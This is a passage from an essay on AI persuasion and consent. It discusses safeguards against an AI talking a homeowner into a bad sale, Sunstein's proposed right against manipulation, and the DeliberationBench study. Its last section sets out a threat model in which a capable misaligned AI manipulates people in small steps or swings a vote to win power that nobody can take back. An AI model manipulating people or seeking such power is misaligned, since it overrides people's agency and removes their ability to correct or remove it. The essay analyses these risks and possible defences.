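Delay helps if persuasion fades, as it mostly did over several months in the experiments with debaters. But the 14 days that European consumers usually have to cancel an online purchase may be too short, since the shift in moral judgments lasted at least that long. A waiting period also doesn't help if the system keeps talking to Ines.

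Other people could review the decision. Suppose the system can talk a reviewer into approving a bad sale half the time. If three reviewers decide independently and all must agree, one bad sale in eight gets through. If they all hear the same pitch and react the same way, half get through. It would be safer to show the reviewers the terms of the sale and keep the system away from them.

All of these measures can fail against a sufficiently capable persuader. A rule that limits what people can consent to doesn't depend on anyone noticing the persuasion. American lawyers, for example, generally may not draft a will that leaves them a large gift, unless the client is a relative. A similar rule could prevent a company from buying the home of anyone its AI has been advising. The company would have nothing to gain from the owner's consent, however it was obtained. The drawback is that Ines couldn't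 sell to the company even if she really wanted to, so such rules make most sense for large, irreversible transactions that benefit the party asking for consent.

### A right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a moral right against manipulation in general, on two grounds. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist ground is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who lack crucial information. An AI that has read all of Ines's messages might know more about her situation than she does, so improvements in AI could weaken the welfarist ground, but not the Kantian one.

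Sunstein wants the legal right not to be manipulated to be much narrower than the moral one. In *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025), he says the legal right should focus on the worst cases, in which people aren't clearly warned that they are agreeing to certain terms and wouldn't consent to them if fully informed. In the interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he says that no legal system has such a right yet, and that someone who unknowingly starts a monthly payment should be able to get out of it. He compares the idea to the right to privacy in 1890, when two lawyers proposed it without knowing exactly what it would cover. He is cautious about applying the right to politics.

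This right would be useful against hidden fees and subscriptions, but it wouldn't help Ines much, because she knows she is selling her house and has read the terms. The right might cover the 20 small steps, because the company never told her what she was getting into. It wouldn't cover carefully chosen true facts, or a year spent changing her standards.

Sunstein would also ban billing people on terms they didn't actively agree to "unless it is clear that they would have agreed" if asked. A company with a good predictive model could claim that millions of customers would clearly have agreed, and charge them based on consent they never gave, so the exception seems less harmless than it would if only obvious cases could qualify.

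### Comparing AI with deliberation

If AI systems are going to influence people anyway, we need some standard for good influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls. In these, a random sample of citizens give their views on some policies, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again. People who disagree about a policy might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind about it.

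Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss one group of proposals with one of six AI models, all since replaced by newer ones. The rest talked to a model about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. After about ten minutes, 44 percent of those who had discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This pattern did not appear among those who had talked about travel.

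The conversations did not reproduce one effect of the deliberative polls, which had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear.

The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much better than others. This should reassure people who worry that one company's model has unusual politics, but it also makes a second model less promising as an independent adviser, because two models that influence people in the same way may also share blind spots.

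Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match the polls. Similar results don't prove that the process was similar, and a model might sometimes give better information than the organizers of a poll did. The benchmark also uses averages, which is a problem for consent because averages can hide what happened to individuals.

The method could still be useful if researchers adapted it to agreements. A hospital could compare how many patients agree to an operation after talking to its AI system with how many agree after seeing balanced materials or talking to staff with no stake in the answer. The hospital would have to explain any large gap.

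### Could an AI win the public's agreement to its own power?

People on internet forums about AI have long argued about a much larger version of Ines's case, in which developers require a very capable AI to get the public's uncoerced consent before carrying out any major plan. Some think this would protect nobody, because the AI could introduce an alien idea through a series of small steps that each seemed reasonable, without lying to or threatening anyone. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that, unlike a salesman, such an AI would be right so often that trusting it would be in people's interest, and they might not notice the one occasion when something was wrong.

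Skeptics have good reasons to doubt that AI could obtain consent so reliably. *Risks from AI persuasion*, which takes the danger seriously, points out that our ancestors probably faced strong selection pressure both to manipulate others and to avoid being manipulated, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left. Secret government research such as the CIA's MKUltra program looked for some without much success. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their political leaning from one party to the other between 2011 and 2017, despite everything the parties spent on persuading them. The post gave a 15 percent chance, which the author calls "very made-up", that AI would become highly persuasive well before it could make long-term plans. Highly persuasive here means that about half of people would come to trust the AI over all other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying.

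Other skeptics add that hardly any politician has risen to power repeatedly in different political systems, which suggests that charisma depends a lot on circumstances. Societies also resist when someone starts gaining too much influence.

These are strong reasons to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything. But the evolutionary argument works best for short conversations with strangers. Our ancestors had much less to gain from ignoring an adviser who was nearly always right. *Risks from AI persuasion* itself suggests that an AI companion might eventually influence people as much as an opinionated spouse does. An AI also wouldn't have to persuade everyone. If it changed the minds of 3 voters in 100, it could turn a 48–52 defeat into a 51–49 victory, and the result would stand even if those voters changed back a month later.

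Winning the vote also wouldn't mean that everyone had consented. Any authority the AI had over the 49 percent who voted no would need some other basis, such as a fair procedure. The value of the majority's consent would depend on whether they would have rejected a plan that was bad by their own standards. They would be more likely to reject such a plan if journalists, rival politicians and other AI systems could freely argue against it.

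*Consent across power differentials* also stresses that people need recourse, meaning room to change their minds and to realize things they couldn't have anticipated. Voters can normally remove a government they regret electing. People would have no such chance if the plan gave the AI control over what they read, or power that nobody could take back.
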